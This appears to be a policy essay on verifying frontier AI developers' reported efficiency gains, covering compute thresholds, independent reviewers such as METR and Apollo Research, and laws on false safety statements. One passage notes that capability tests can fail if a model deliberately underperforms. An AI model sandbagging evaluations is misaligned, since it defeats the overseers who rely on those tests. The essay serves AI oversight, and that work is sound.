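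The calendar rule must also cover the strongest model inside the company. Otherwise Tarn could meet the deadline by assessing a weaker released model on 10 July while its staff used a much stronger one.

Raw compute is the easiest of these measures for an outsider to confirm, but developers have many ways to get more capability from less of it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model can save up to about ten times the training compute, and that enlarging one can save 20% to 76%. Letting a model use 100 to 1,000 times more compute when it answers can also reduce training compute by roughly a factor of 100. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for these savings, which would mean, for example, treating a reused model trained with 10²⁵ operations as though it had taken up to 10²⁶.

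This kind of correction is also an efficiency estimate, but a regulator would set it once for all developers, so no developer could adjust it for a particular model. The numbers are rough, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

A proposal to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute has aged badly. The rationale was that smaller amounts seemed to have little effect on general performance. The proposal concerned a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its rule would probably have excluded the reasoning training that made OpenAI's o1 so much better than GPT-4o. Counting all fine-tuning is better, but it would probably still have raised o1's raw total by less than 10%, so a raw-compute limit also needs capability tests.

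Short capability tests would have flagged Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score on Anthropic's coding test rose by 26 points. These tests measure something closer to the danger than loss does, and they include gains from every stage of training. They can fail if they become too easy, if the developer doesn't give the model enough time or the right tools, or if the model deliberately does badly. A company has less incentive to understate scores on tests it also uses in its advertising, because it wants those scores to be high.

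Anthropic's policy allows for a backstop. The company says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that call for less demanding versions of its planned precautions, but it hasn't yet specified any.

### Repeating the measurement

Back-checks were part of the package that made Gujarat's auditors more accurate. But a developer trains too few frontier models for random checks on a fifth of them to be adequate. If it trained three models a year and each had a one-in-five chance of being checked, there would be a 51% chance that none was checked that year. A reviewer should instead check every figure just below the trigger and sample the work behind it.

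Suppose Tarn fitted its old curve to 40 small training runs. The reviewer picks eight at random and repeats them with Tarn's code and data. If Tarn had recorded ten of the 40 wrongly, the reviewer would have a 92% chance of picking at least one of them. Repeating eight small runs costs little compared with training a frontier model, so expense should not be a serious obstacle.

Repeating the runs would expose invented results, but not whether Tarn left out inconvenient runs or tuned the old method unusually well, so the reviewer also needs the complete log of small runs, with the dates of each change to the curve. The reviewer should calculate K first with Tarn's registered method and then with a different reasonable one. If the first result differs from Tarn's figure, that suggests an error or a false report. The difference between the reviewer's two results shows how much the choice of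 method mattered.

Other unpublished records would also help, including saved versions from each training stage, the efficiency gain that Tarn assumed in its budget, and which models its staff used. Outsiders could not reconstruct these from a published K.

Developers can fairly cite confidentiality as a reason not to publish such material, but it is a poor reason to withhold it from a reviewer bound to secrecy. Anthropic accepts this distinction in principle. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, and instead offers evaluators deep access to the company's information.

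Confidentiality still keeps some evidence from the public. Bot Mutiny reports that the material METR saw at Anthropic but could not describe publicly included estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider would need to check K. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside four companies, stated that almost no undisclosed redactions mattered to its conclusions. Confidentiality seems to be a bigger problem for efficiency than for some other safety questions because the evidence about efficiency is itself a trade secret.

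Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to publish as much as possible anyway. If evaluators release only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and companies can more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She also considers most companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify. For K, Tarn could publish the baseline, the date, the full range and the number of methods it tried, while keeping the curves confidential. This would show competitors how fast Tarn was improving without revealing how it achieved the improvement.

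### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains unusually detailed terms for outside review. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic's staff. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income.

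External reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They also judge whether the public redactions are reasonable. These terms work well for reviewing an argument, but reviewers can't repeat a measurement with only a report and 30 days. Reviewers may not disclose proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, and the policy does not specify who pays them.

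Each year, an outside party separately reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. For a fourfold trigger, the reviewer could confirm that the company had calculated K on time and miss that the figure was far too low.

METR has stricter rules about money than Anthropic's policy requires. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free computation on their models. During its study of Anthropic's pace, a team member received a job offer from the company and declined it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict check that person's work.

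Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this still falls well short of independence. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that under accountants' rules, having lived with or dated the people being audited would be a conflict of interest. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

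METR's record partly answers the charge about social ties. In its May review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had had only the company's evidence. Anthropic's power over access is a more serious problem. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the later study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also recognised that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

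Anthropic improved the terms in October 2026, when it began giving METR staff roughly the access its own risk teams have. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, and can require redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand. For the November study, which METR had begun in August, Anthropic could redact anything not public. The new categories still include model architecture, so they could cover part of the evidence for an efficiency gain.

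In both arrangements, METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. This stops a company from making an incomplete review look complete, though it doesn't let readers check the result.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

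Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that managers had picked the lowest of five efficiency estimates, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or records of the choice before publishing the claim. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could still report the refusal.

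Who should pay reviewers remains unsettled. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. A pool could work much as it did in Gujarat. Developers would pay in according to their size, and a public body would assign reviewers at a fixed fee.

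A pool of reviewers could fail for lack of qualified people. Few organisations understand frontier training well enough to dispute a scaling curve, and many of the people who do have worked for a developer or hope to. Strict conflict-of-interest rules might exclude all of them. Rotating reviewers and barring them from other work for the developer for a few years would be more practical than demanding that they have no connections. The reviewers' findings also need to affect what the developer does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they carry little weight in decisions about development.

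### False statements and whistleblowers

California, the European Union and US securities regulators can punish some false statements about AI, but the laws they enforce were not written for efficiency estimates.

SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also follow their own published safety frameworks and may not mislead the public about whether they do. If Tarn put a fourfold trigger in its framework, the state could enforce that trigger. Tarn could still change the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

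The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A defensible method would usually qualify as reasonable, so the dispute would be about good faith, which is hard to disprove without internal messages. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. If avoiding an assessment is worth $10 million to Tarn, a single penalty would not deter it, even if the state were certain to catch the violation.

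The EU AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. This power took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help.

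The word "incomplete" is useful against selective reporting. If the Commission asked Tarn for every estimate of K it had made, leaving out the high ones would be a violation even if the reported figure was defensible. If the Commission asked only for Tarn's best estimate, it would receive only that estimate. With a turnover of €5 billion, Tarn could face a fine of €150 million. At the earlier odds of detection, the expected fine would be about €40 million for a false figure but only €2.3 million for a selective one.

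US securities law applies most strongly to half-truths. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, a company may not omit a material fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that even an honestly held opinion in a share registration can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. For example, "We believe K is 3.5" could mislead investors if the company doesn't disclose that four of its five methods gave results above 4.

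Securities disclosure rules protect people who buy and sell shares. To break these rules, an omission has to matter to investors, who can generally recover only their financial losses. An understated efficiency gain might make a company look weaker than it is, or matter to investors only if a scandal followed. A company like Anthropic that describes its progress in a share filing faces real liability under these rules, but they do not replace a safety law.

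Any of these laws would be more useful if developers had to register their methods in advance. A company can currently defend reporting the lowest of five results. If Tarn had registered one method and then used another without saying so, its claim to have followed the registered method would be false. In the earlier example, requiring registration would raise the chance of proof from 1.5% to 27%.

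It would also give employees something definite to report. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report a violation or a serious danger, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who fits scaling curves may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, people who report securities violations can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected when the penalties exceed $1 million.

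Internal reporting channels matter too, because an employee may want to raise a doubt before accusing anyone of breaking the law. Anthropic must provide a board member to receive complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports of possible violations. These measures help little if only a few people see the estimates, so a developer should let everyone who worked on a measurement see the published figure and record any disagreement.

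### A combination for a voluntary policy

A developer could adopt the easiest safeguards without waiting for a law. It would register its method before each large run and compare each new model directly with the last one it fully assessed. It would have to do a full assessment when the upper estimate of K reached 4, raw compute had tripled, a short capability test showed a large gain, or six months had passed. This rule would cover any model that most of the developer's employees could use.

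The developer would publish the range for K with each result, and an outside reviewer would check every estimate whose range came close to the trigger. The reviewer should have no financial stake in the company and be free to describe any missing evidence. Most of this requires only record-keeping and some small training runs. The main expense is the extra assessments, and a developer could fairly ask to use a shorter one when a backstop applies but the model has barely changed.

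The developer could still abandon such a policy, for example if a competitor pulled ahead, but it would have to do so openly.

### A combination for a binding rule

A legal limit on training needs stronger safeguards, because the developer has far more to gain from a low figure. The regulator should set the method and the reference model for all developers, assign the reviewers, and pay them from a common fund. It should also impose a raw-compute limit that applies whatever K is, and revise both limits on a fixed schedule. Developers would keep training logs and saved versions of their models for unannounced checks.

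If the upper estimate passed the limit, training would pause for a few weeks while reviewers repeated the measurement. The developer could resume if the reviewers found that the model was below the limit. Fines should depend on turnover, and whistleblower protection should cover everyone who handles the training records.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection to a mandatory rule than to a voluntary policy. A regulator that held every developer's scaling curves would be an attractive target for spies, and a leak could speed up the whole industry. Reviewers should therefore work on the developers' own computers and take away only their conclusions and a record of their checks. Pausing a large run is also expensive because it leaves costly chips idle. This cost would be lower if the rule applied only to the few developers near the frontier and let them use the chips for other permitted work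 during a pause.
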